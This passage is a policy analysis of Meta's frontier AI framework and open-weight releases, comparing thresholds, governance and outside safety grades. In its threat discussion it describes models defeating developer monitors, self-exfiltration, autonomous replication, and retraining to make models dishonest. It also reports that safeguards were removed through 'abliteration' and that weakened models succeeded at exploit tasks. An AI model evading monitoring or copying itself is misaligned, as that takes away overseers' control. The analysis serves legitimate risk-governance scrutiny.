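Meta defines both of its loss-of-control outcomes in terms of the developer's ability to test a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The testing outcome matters at least as much for open weights as for a hosted model, because Meta cannot withdraw a downloaded model if the tests prove misleading. The monitoring outcome hardly fits open weights, because when someone runs a model on a private computer, Meta has no monitor for the model to defeat.

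As a result, a reassuring score on the monitoring test can be misleading. Suppose a model cannot reliably get past Meta's monitors, reaches no checkpoint and so receives a Moderate rating. That rating makes sense if Meta hosts the model, because the monitors would catch most misbehaviour. But if Meta publishes the weights, the model runs without Meta's monitors, and the rating rests partly on a safeguard that is no longer there. For an open release, it would be more useful to know how much harm the model could do without monitoring.

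Meta has set aside self-exfiltration and autonomous replication as emerging dangers. Self-exfiltration no longer matters once the weights are public, because there is nothing left to steal. Autonomous replication matters more, because any agent with an internet connection can download another copy of the model. Magic, a coding company whose policy METR quotes, sets its replication threshold at a model that could maintain itself through cybercrime and make arbitrarily many copies "if given access to its own weights and prompted to do so". Publishing the weights meets the access condition for everyone, so anyone could then prompt such a model to replicate. That danger mixes misuse with loss of control, and Meta's separate categories handle it badly.

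Propensity tests also lose much of their value after a release, because they describe the version Meta uploaded, and people who download it can retrain it to lie or ignore instructions. Collman and colleagues criticised the 2025 framework for largely failing to acknowledge that releasing weights in effect also releases every version that others will make from them. Meta's promise to retrain a copy before an open release covers only the model's abilities, not how easily retraining could make it dishonest or disobedient.

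The operators of an open model can do some of the monitoring. A hospital that runs one on its own servers can log everything the model does and shut it down, and it may watch more closely than Meta would. Meta also offers open tools, including LlamaFirewall, which can audit a model's written reasoning. But these arrangements are voluntary, and careless or malicious operators are the least likely to adopt them. Meta would hear about a failure only if somebody reported it.

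In 2025 Meta listed "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as an area for research. The corresponding line in 2026 refers only to post-deployment monitoring of models, and the change log does not mention the edit. Meta may have wanted a broader phrase, but the new one no longer singles out open-source models, which are the hardest to monitor.

### Immature tests and nearer dangers

One good reply from Meta's defenders is that the measurements are immature, so a fixed threshold would be arbitrary. Meta says threat modelling in this area "remains nascent", and others agree. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* after the February 2025 one still calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Meta's 2026 section is fairly ambitious by comparison.

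The reply works well against the charge that Meta's numbers are too rough, but it is a weaker defence of the 2025 omission, since DeepMind faced the same uncertainty and still published exploratory levels. Immature tests are also a stronger reason for caution about open weights than about a hosted model, because a company hosting its model may still notice in use what a test missed.

The other reply is that misuse is the more immediate danger from published weights. Meta's 2026 text says that cyber and biological catastrophes are more likely to come from attackers using a deployed model, open or closed, whereas loss of control may be about equally likely with any deployment, including internal use. Open-weight models also tend to lag behind the best closed models, so if an AI system escapes human control, it will probably be a newer one inside a laboratory. Criminals, by contrast, already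 use modified open-weight models. A company with only one testing team would be right to start with misuse.

Even if developers are equally likely to lose control of open and closed models, they may have a harder time regaining control of open ones, because a company can shut down only the copies it holds. The argument from timing is better, but it justifies only a delay in writing loss-of-control rules for open weights, because open-weight models are just months behind closed ones.

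Experience with closed models suggests that some problems appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before allowing wider use as an agent inside the company. Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring, because long tasks on a network are hard to test in a short time. The institute concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control.

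An open-weight developer has to do this monitoring before release because it can't do it afterwards. Meta ran earlier versions of Muse Spark on its own servers for about six months before publishing the weights of version 1.2, which gave it a chance to find such problems. Meta's framework does not require a period of monitored use before an open release.

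## Models and developers that no framework covers

Meta's promises to test, retrain and monitor models apply only to those it counts as "Frontier AI". For other models, the framework does not require Meta to assign a risk level, retrain a copy or publish a preparedness report, though Meta's ordinary safety reviews still apply. Several makers of leading open-weight models have no framework, so outsiders have no published rule to check their releases against.

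### "Match or exceed" or only "exceed"

In the introduction to its 2025 framework, Meta said the framework covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, in line with the company's Seoul promise. The appendix of definitions mentioned only models that "exceed" them.

Suppose one company leads the field, a second releases a model exactly as good, and a third stays four months behind. The second company's model counts as frontier AI under "match or exceed" but not under "exceed". The third company has no frontier models under either wording, because each of its releases is weaker than an existing model. It could publish weights for years, each model more capable than the last, and never have to test one under the framework. Both wordings allow this because they compare a model with its rivals instead of with a fixed level of danger. The appendix's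 wording is worse because it also exempts a developer that catches up.

Readers would normally follow the appendix definition, and Meta's 2026 change log quotes the "exceed" wording as the one it replaced. But the difference may have been a drafting slip, because Meta's Seoul promise covered models that match the frontier, and Meta could not have kept that promise under the "exceed" wording.

It is also hard to say when a model matches the frontier. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, finished just behind the best closed models on many benchmarks, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. A company with such a model could have argued either way about whether Meta's 2025 rules applied.

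### The definition Meta adopted in 2026

Meta now counts a new or substantially modified model as Frontier AI if it meets any one of three tests. The first compares its abilities with those of other models, the second compares them with those of an earlier dangerous model, and the third compares the amount of computing used with a fixed threshold.

The comparison test covers a model that is reasonably likely to be more capable, in any of the framework's risk areas, than "our existing models or the most advanced models". The "or" is ambiguous. "Taller than Tom or Dick" usually means taller than both, and on that reading a model must surpass the industry's best in some risk area, so the test again fails to cover a trailing developer's models. If surpassing either is enough, a model only has to improve on Meta's own earlier ones, which nearly every new flagship does. The second reading is more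 plausible, because on the first there would be little reason to mention Meta's existing models.

The precedent test covers any model at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Meta set that precedent in April 2026 by rating Muse Spark High for chemical and biological risk. Any later Meta model at least as advanced as Muse Spark is now covered, even if the rest of the industry has moved far ahead. This largely fixes the flaw in the 2025 definition for Meta, but it wouldn't help a company that copied the definition and had never judged any model to be that dangerous. Meta also doesn't specify whether "advanced" means general ability or ability in the dangerous field. A small model trained heavily on biology might match Muse Spark in that field but be much weaker at everything else.

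The compute test covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict anything. Under the other two tests, Meta must estimate a model's dangerous abilities to decide whether its framework requires it to measure them.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Meta's threshold.

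### Which open-weight models qualify

The computing used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

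Z.AI pre-trained GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters (40 billion active), on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face. The formula gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifteenth of Meta's threshold and somewhat below the EU's. The estimate excludes later training, which can add a good deal.

There appears to be no published estimate for the other models in the table below, so their figures are only illustrations. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need pre-training on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times as many tokens as GLM-5. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it used the same share of them per token as GLM-5 and trained on the same amount of text, its pre-training took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below Meta's. The table applies Meta's definitions as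 if each developer had adopted them.

| Model | Exceeds the most advanced models (2025 appendix) | Meets the comparison or precedent test (2026) | Reaches 10²⁶ operations (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | No | Yes, unless it is weaker than Muse Spark | No estimate; unlikely from pre-training alone |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | No | Probably not | No estimate; very unlikely |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | No | Yes, if it improves on Moonshot's earlier models in a risk area | No estimate; perhaps a quarter of the way |
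| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Not overall | Yes, for hacking | No estimate; GLM-5 reached about 7% |

The 2026 definition therefore covers large new models much better than the 2025 one did, almost entirely because of its tests of ability. It still leaves a gap for small models. Muse Glimmer is a small model distilled from a larger one, so it is probably weaker than Meta's existing models in every risk area. If so, it is not Frontier AI, and Meta's promise to train a copy for greater ability before publishing the weights did not apply to it. Meta still gave Glimmer a risk rating, so it seems to have followed at least part of the procedure voluntarily.

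Fine-tuning creates another gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI improved GLM-5.3's coding and agentic work over its predecessor, GLM-5.2, solely by fine-tuning, and that the company considered the model's increased hacking skill serious enough to test before releasing the weights. Under Meta's rules, a model with a "non-material" modification inherits the original's risk level even if the modification increases dangerous abilities. Meta does not define "material". If it treated a fine-tuning run like Z.AI's as non-material, a model could gain serious hacking skills and keep its predecessor's Moderate rating. The comparison test would prevent this only if Meta first decided that the model was "substantially modified".

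### Who has a framework

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has outside experts review AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and recommended that Mistral publish one. The broadest list of companies with frameworks is METR's, from December 2025.

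| Developer | Joined the Seoul commitments? | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes, rewritten in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, with capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Nvidia | Yes, in 2025 | Yes, with conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes, with neither thresholds nor conditions for halting |
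| Mistral | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Z.AI | Yes | None by June 2026; later co-wrote advice for the field |
| MiniMax | Yes, in 2025 | Not on METR's list |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot | No | Not on METR's list |
| Xiaomi | No | Not on METR's list |

The institute did not review Moonshot, MiniMax or Xiaomi, so neither source would include a framework that any of them published in 2026.

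Z.AI has done the most since June, as its staff wrote advice for open-weight developers with Concordia AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral do not appear to have published frameworks in that time.

A count of companies with frameworks overstates how many have rules that could stop a release. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but METR found no level of ability in it at which Cohere would have to act. Nvidia's covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Microsoft's is closer to Meta's, with levels from low to critical. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it gives an expert meaningful help in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled attacker to build and use.

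### What the others signed

Mistral and Z.AI are the clearest cases of a broken promise. Both agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by the February 2025 summit, and neither had published one 16 months later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the agreement, so they broke no such promise, but the same questions apply to their models.

DeepSeek did sign a Chinese document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024, along with sixteen other Chinese companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The name is also translated as "Security and Safety Commitments", because the same Chinese word means both. The companies made general promises about safety teams, testing models before release and being open about what their models can do. Carnegie saw a strong resemblance between these commitments and the industry's international efforts, and described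 a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers about the need for safeguards.

The Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul commitments less closely on publishing thresholds, which matters most here. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their thresholds, but DeepSeek has published none, whatever it does internally under the Chinese commitments.

DeepSeek may do a fair amount of safety testing. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported, citing a single unnamed person, that the company had tested its models internally for frontier risks. The newspaper noted that Chinese companies do not announce such test results as American ones do.

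The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The count treats every release alike, so if many were minor variants, the percentage exaggerates the problem. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. More tellingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

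Chinese researchers know how to assess the risks of AI models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory in five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The laboratory's earlier report, from July 2025, also covered biological and chemical risks, and it proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a developer must not let a model cross. Commercial developers in China could build on this work to adopt a similar scheme.

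### Whether Chinese regulation does the same work

A defender of the Chinese companies can reply that they don't need voluntary frameworks because the state already regulates them. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* points out that the government imposes many of China's safeguards through rules on algorithms, generative AI, synthetic content and AI agents. A binding rule is usually better than a promise a company can rewrite, and the Chinese government can stop a release whether or not the developer has published a threshold.

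According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or acquire permissions without authorisation, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do. A company can therefore comply with the rules without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

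Rules about applications also work poorly for open-weight models. They can be enforced against a company that runs a chatbot for users in China, but they do little to stop someone in another country from downloading the same model, removing its refusals and running it privately. Nobody can prevent this once the developer has published the weights, and Chinese rules barely cover the decision to publish.

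The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit for their country's regulation, but called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That criticism is harsh if the government is preparing stricter rules. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, as open models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier. If Beijing based developers' duties on their models' capabilities, the case for relying on government rules would be much stronger, at least for Chinese developers.

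### Whether followers add little risk

The other reply is that developers behind the frontier add little danger, so it hardly matters that many have no framework. Government tests of Kimi K3, reported by TechInformed, give this some support. K3 failed all 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript, to run commands of the attacker's choice. The most capable comparison models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. But the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models, which ordinary users cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For some purposes, an attacker might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

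Z.AI published GLM-5.3 about a month after K3's weights were due, and it is a harder case for the defenders. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, which also uses flaws in V8. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. Anthropic also edited the weights of a copy of GLM-5.3 to weaken its tendency to refuse, a method called "abliteration", and the copy could still do most of its normal work.

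Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result. GLM-5.3 is further behind in Z.AI's own figures. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company says GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 78.0% and completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these numbers. Both accounts could be true, since GLM-5.3 could trail Anthropic's newest model and still equal an earlier one. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models because of what they can do, so a developer well behind Anthropic can still release a model with abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

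Z.AI delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks and planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia's staff wrote a framework with Z.AI, so he is not a disinterested judge. The limit on sensitive functions is less reassuring, because on downloaded weights it works only as long as the model keeps refusing restricted requests. Z.AI had published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which test result, if any, would have led it to keep the weights private.

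## Who decides, and how easily the rules can change

A published threshold is of limited use to outsiders unless they know who applies it and who can change it. Meta has published thresholds twice. Both times, it kept the power to change them and let its own executives judge whether a model had crossed one.

### One model under the 2025 rules

If Meta had trained a frontier model in the autumn of 2025 and noticed that it was good at biology, its staff would first have had to choose which tests to run, because Meta had no fixed set for every model. They would have tested an early version, and experts would have discussed whether its skills were "sufficient" for a threat scenario. If the case was close, Meta might have run an uplift study. "Senior-level decision-makers" would have given final approval to the finding. Outside experts could contribute where Meta thought it appropriate, but they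 had no vote under the framework.

The research and product teams, joined by a wider group "as needed", would then have reviewed the risk that remained after safeguards. Finally, a "leadership team" would have asked for more testing, required better safeguards or approved the release. Meta did not list refusing a release as an option, although leaders could have prevented one by repeatedly asking for better safeguards.

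The uplift finding mattered more than the final approval. "Do not release" was a fairly firm rule, and leaders who published the weights of a High model would plainly have broken it. But if they had decided that the uplift was not quite "significant", the model would have been rated Moderate, and they could have published it without breaking any rule. Outsiders could not have seen how close the decision was, because the 2025 framework did not commit Meta to publishing a model's risk level or the reasons for it.

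### Benefits and costs

Meta also said in 2025 that it would weigh benefits against risks for every model below the Critical level. It explained that benefits are hard to measure because they may appear at a different time from the risks, the value of scientific research is difficult to quantify, and people disagree about how much an economic gain matters to society. But Meta gave no method for comparing benefits with risks, so a reader cannot tell how large a benefit would justify a given risk, or who would estimate either one.

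This matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. Meta wrote that considering benefits leads it to safeguards that reduce significant risks without eliminating the benefits. A company can add a filter to a hosted model and keep most of the product's value. For an open release, the most dependable safeguard is often to keep the weights private, which removes the benefit the company wanted from openness. A company that avoids safeguards that eliminate benefits will therefore be reluctant to keep the weights private, even when that would work best.

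In 2026, Meta dropped the sentence about weighing benefits for models below Critical, but kept its general section on benefits almost unchanged. It also dropped a statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models", and now lists weights among the things it shares when its framework permits. Both edits make the text a little less favourable to release, and neither appears in the change log.

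Cost also affects how Meta protects its most dangerous models. In both versions, Meta promises to protect the weights of a Critical model from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Technical feasibility is a fair limit, but the commercial condition allows Meta to accept a greater risk of theft when preventing it would cost too much. Meta does not attach this condition to High models, so on paper it has a stricter duty to protect a less dangerous model. Perhaps Meta added the condition because security for a Critical model could be extremely expensive. But a thief could publish the weights, and the public would then face the same danger as from an open release that Meta had refused to approve.

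### Two officials in 2026

The 2026 framework replaces the unnamed leaders with two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who together assign the risk level. One passage says that either of them can then decide whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment. A later passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director apparently cannot approve a model alone. Meta doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. The officer would presumably have the final say, because the director works under the officer, who also has to make sure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power.

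| Step | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Staff choose; no fixed set | Staff choose; some named examples |
| Judging dangerous abilities | Experts, without fixed scores | Experts, with example scores for hacking and loss of control |
| Setting the risk level | Senior managers approve the uplift finding | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Judging the safeguards | Leadership team, after internal review | Chief AI Officer or director, with example refusal scores for biology |
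| Approving release | Leadership team | Chief AI Officer |
| Securing a Critical model | As far as "commercially practicable" | The same |
| Weighing benefits | For any model below Critical | In general terms |

Naming the officials is an improvement, because people now know whose decision it was. But the Chief AI Officer has a strong interest in releasing models. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) describes Alexandr Wang as Meta's AI chief and quotes him calling the model "very competitive with frontier models". According to Fortune (2026), Wang reorganised Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs after the company spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in his data business, Scale AI. If Wang holds the Chief AI Officer post described in the framework, the person who leads the laboratory and promotes its models also makes the final decision on whether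 they are too dangerous to release.

This does not show that Wang has decided badly, and anyone in his job would have the same conflict of interest. He probably also understands the models better than a board member would. Meta does separate the two roles earlier, by withholding some of its safety tests from the teams that train the models so that they cannot tune a model to pass. That makes the results more trustworthy, but Meta does not require a similar separation when someone decides what the results mean.

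### What the board can do

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Meta's framework specifies "[no] Board power over deployment decisions". This slightly overstates the evidence they were given, which was only that Meta had not specified what power the board has over such decisions. The framework gives the board "oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance", and a company's board can normally overrule its executives, so Meta's could presumably stop a release. The weakness is that the framework does not require anyone to tell the board before Meta publishes the weights of a High model. That may change under the reported plans for the board to define safety criteria.

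The institute's evidence allows a comparison with four other developers.

| Company | Who decides on deployment | Who oversees the decision | Audit in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, and must approve some | Outside review of procedures about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee, which can reverse the decision | Outside audits of security for High models |
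| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "governance function" | No board committee named | None described |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, supported by a director | Board, for compliance in general | None described |
| xAI | Not stated | None named | None described |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust and the board must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed depends largely on a comparison with its competitors' risks.

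Executives make the decisions at most of these companies, and Meta's arrangements are clearer than Google DeepMind's or xAI's. Meta's board has no defined role, but publishing weights does not explain this, since OpenAI has also published weights and has a board committee that can intervene. The companies also weigh benefits against risks. Anthropic's risk reports compare the two, and xAI reserves the right to deploy a model if its expected benefits outweigh the risks identified using a particular benchmark.

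A second opinion on an open-weight release has to come before the weights are uploaded. OpenAI's committee could reverse the launch of a hosted model a week later, but not the release of gpt-oss. Meta's 2026 framework distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from internal use to open release. Open release is the only kind Meta cannot reverse, and the framework requires extra testing before it but not approval from anyone more senior.

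Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that businesses using its open models can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned against a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a good argument for letting a hospital choose its own filters. But Mistral itself decides privately to publish the weights, and that decision affects people who never download the model.

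### Reports, complaints and annual reviews

The 2026 framework makes Meta's decisions easier to check. Meta promises that its preparedness reports will justify each risk rating and deployment decision, and describe the internal process that recommended the model. Meta may redact trade secrets or other information as appropriate under law, but should explain the redactions as far as it safely can. If Meta's leaders rated a borderline model Moderate, outsiders could now see and criticise the decision.

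The timing is less satisfactory, because Meta promises to publish the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not clearly mean before it. Meta published its Muse Spark report 20 days after announcing the results. A delay like that matters little for a hosted model, which Meta could still change in response to criticism, but with an open release, thousands of people would have the weights before critics got the evidence.

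Meta also says it is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose, with protection from retaliation. All reports will go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. An employee who believes the Chief AI Officer approved a model improperly would therefore be complaining partly to him. Anthropic lets employees send reports to someone who does not work under its Responsible Scaling Officer, and sends complaints about that officer to a board member. The institute's reviewers also doubted that Meta's culture matches its policy, citing the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

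Meta will now review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the rules are inadequate or that it is not following them. It will publish each new version with a justification in a change log. In 2025 it said only that it expected to make updates.

Lawmakers may have prompted some of these additions. The institute's summary of legislation in California, New York and Illinois includes an annual review and publication of any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California's law also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and Meta uses the same phrase. If Meta added these provisions to satisfy the law, it cannot remove them as easily as a voluntary promise.

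### Changing the rules

Neither version limits what Meta can change. Under both, Meta may remove a catastrophic outcome or threat scenario that it decides no longer meets its criteria. In 2026 Meta specified that the director and the Chief AI Officer confirm each new version. The people whose decisions the framework is supposed to constrain can therefore loosen it, and Meta requires no waiting period before a new version takes effect.

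Suppose a High model gives safe responses to 70% of the dangerous biology requests in Meta's example test, where the framework expects 80%. The two officials could improve the model's safeguards, or they could let it pass by publishing a new version of the framework with a minimum of 70% and a paragraph explaining why. Meta has dropped the 2025 procedure for re-scoring Critical models, but the 2026 text does not prevent the company from changing a threshold after seeing a model's results.

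The main protection against this is that people would notice, but that depends on the change log, which has been unreliable so far. The log has entries for 3 February 2025 and 7 April 2026 but none for version 1.1. The institute dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2025, and a copy of the newsroom post in which Meta (2025) presented the framework shows both the February and July dates. An archived copy of version 1.1 gives only the February date, so the July date is likely but not certain.

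Version 1.1 still contains the passages that critics attacked in February 2025, including the "uniquely enable" test, so the update probably did not change the central thresholds. It may have corrected only minor errors. A change log should let readers confirm that, but this one does not mention version 1.1.

The entry for April 2026 is much fuller, and Meta deserves credit for listing its most embarrassing change, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". But the entry leaves out several edits that affect the thresholds, such as the new baseline for "net new" outcomes. It also gives no reasons for the changes, although Meta promises in the same document to justify each update. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to record how and why they changed their frameworks, with a version number and a date, and Meta's log is incomplete by that standard.

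### The retreat from pause pledges

The institute's reviewers concluded that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers are not neutral, but their account of the changes is specific enough to assess.

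Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally, but version 3 of its policy promises only to consider a pause, and the decision depends partly on what competitors do. The company now separates the measures it will take itself from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry, and it has replaced some firm commitments with public goals. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' releases create, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other companies. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

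The reviewers wrote that "all the developers" excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. Meta's 2026 framework contains no such clause, although its uplift studies may compare a new model with existing ones, which can have a similar effect.

Meta's retreat is also smaller than the new label suggests. Under the 2025 rules, work on a Critical model could resume once Meta had "identified" adequate safeguards. The explanation in the 2026 framework requires Meta to have defined, implemented and validated them. A pause could therefore last longer under the new rules, if Meta follows the explanation rather than the looser wording in the framework's table.

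A company can reasonably make a pause conditional on others pausing too. If it stops alone while less careful rivals continue, the danger may arrive almost as soon, and the company will have less influence over how the industry handles it. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all endorsed the option of a pause. But the conditions are hard to meet, since several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop at once, on verifiable terms. None of them has agreed to go first or defined what would trigger the pause.

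Rules that let a developer lower its safeguards to match a rival are riskier for open-weight models, because the developer cannot restore those safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

### Judgement and publicity

Meta defends its discretion mainly on the grounds that evaluating AI models is "a nascent science". A fixed test can indeed become obsolete quickly, as the jump in Muse Spark's Cybench scores within about three months showed. If Meta's rules had set a particular Cybench score as the limit for release, the company might soon have had to either hold back harmless models or ignore its own rule. Meta therefore has a good reason to let experts choose the tests and interpret the results.

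Immature tests do not justify the rest of Meta's discretion, such as limiting security to what is commercially practicable or giving the final say to the executive responsible for the models. If anything, uncertain results make it more important who decides, because someone who wants the release can more easily interpret them as permitting it. This is the usual argument for independent sign-off. Meta also published example scores in 2026, 14 months after saying that current evaluations could not support fixed metrics. The science may have improved since then, but some of the numbers are so simple that Meta could probably have offered similar ones earlier.

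Defenders can also argue, with some truth, that publishing a framework holds a company to account, even if the company wrote the rules and can rewrite them. Critics could show that "Stop" had become "Develop with Mitigations" because Meta had published both versions, and California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But publicity did not prevent four leading companies from weakening their pledges. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, which shows that they care about their reputations but not that they have changed a release decision.

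A legal duty to comply can also make companies write vaguer rules. If a company can break the law by missing a threshold it set itself, its lawyers have a reason to prefer "as appropriate" to a number. Regulators would then be enforcing rules that the company can hardly break.

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model itself rather than rely on the developer's description, an advantage in accountability that Meta mentions in both versions of its framework. They may find that Meta's rating was wrong. Such a finding could influence Meta's next decision, but the model would already be public.

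## Grades from outside raters

Outside organisations ranked Meta fourth in two detailed assessments of AI companies' safety work, one covering nine companies and the other twelve, but neither assessment gave it good marks. The raters relied mostly on what companies publish, so their grades are better evidence of what the companies' documents contain than of how the companies make decisions.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

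The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means being prepared to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute told them what each letter means but set no fixed weights, so each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an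 F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

The last column of the table shows whether the company's most capable model was available for download when the institute collected its evidence.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Frontier weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | No |
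| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | No |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | No |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | Yes |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | Yes |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI and Z.ai fell. It also barely earned its new D+, scoring 1.32 when the cutoff is 1.3. Even with all seven experts grading a domain, one of them giving Meta a D instead of a C would have lowered its overall score by about 0.024, roughly enough to return it to a D. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

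### The reviewers' reasons for Meta's grades

Meta received a C- for its safety framework, its best grade in any domain. The reviewers had evidence from both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the framework. They credited Meta with "strong threat modeling" but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also objected that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk" and leaves "thresholds undisclosed", and that Meta had retreated from its promise to pause.

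Meta still excludes risks that fail its four criteria, so the complaint about scope is fair. The complaint about thresholds is only partly right, because the 2026 framework publishes some thresholds for hacking and long software tasks. The reviewers may have been objecting to the lack of a capability score for biology, although biology and chemistry are the area in which Meta rated Muse Spark High.

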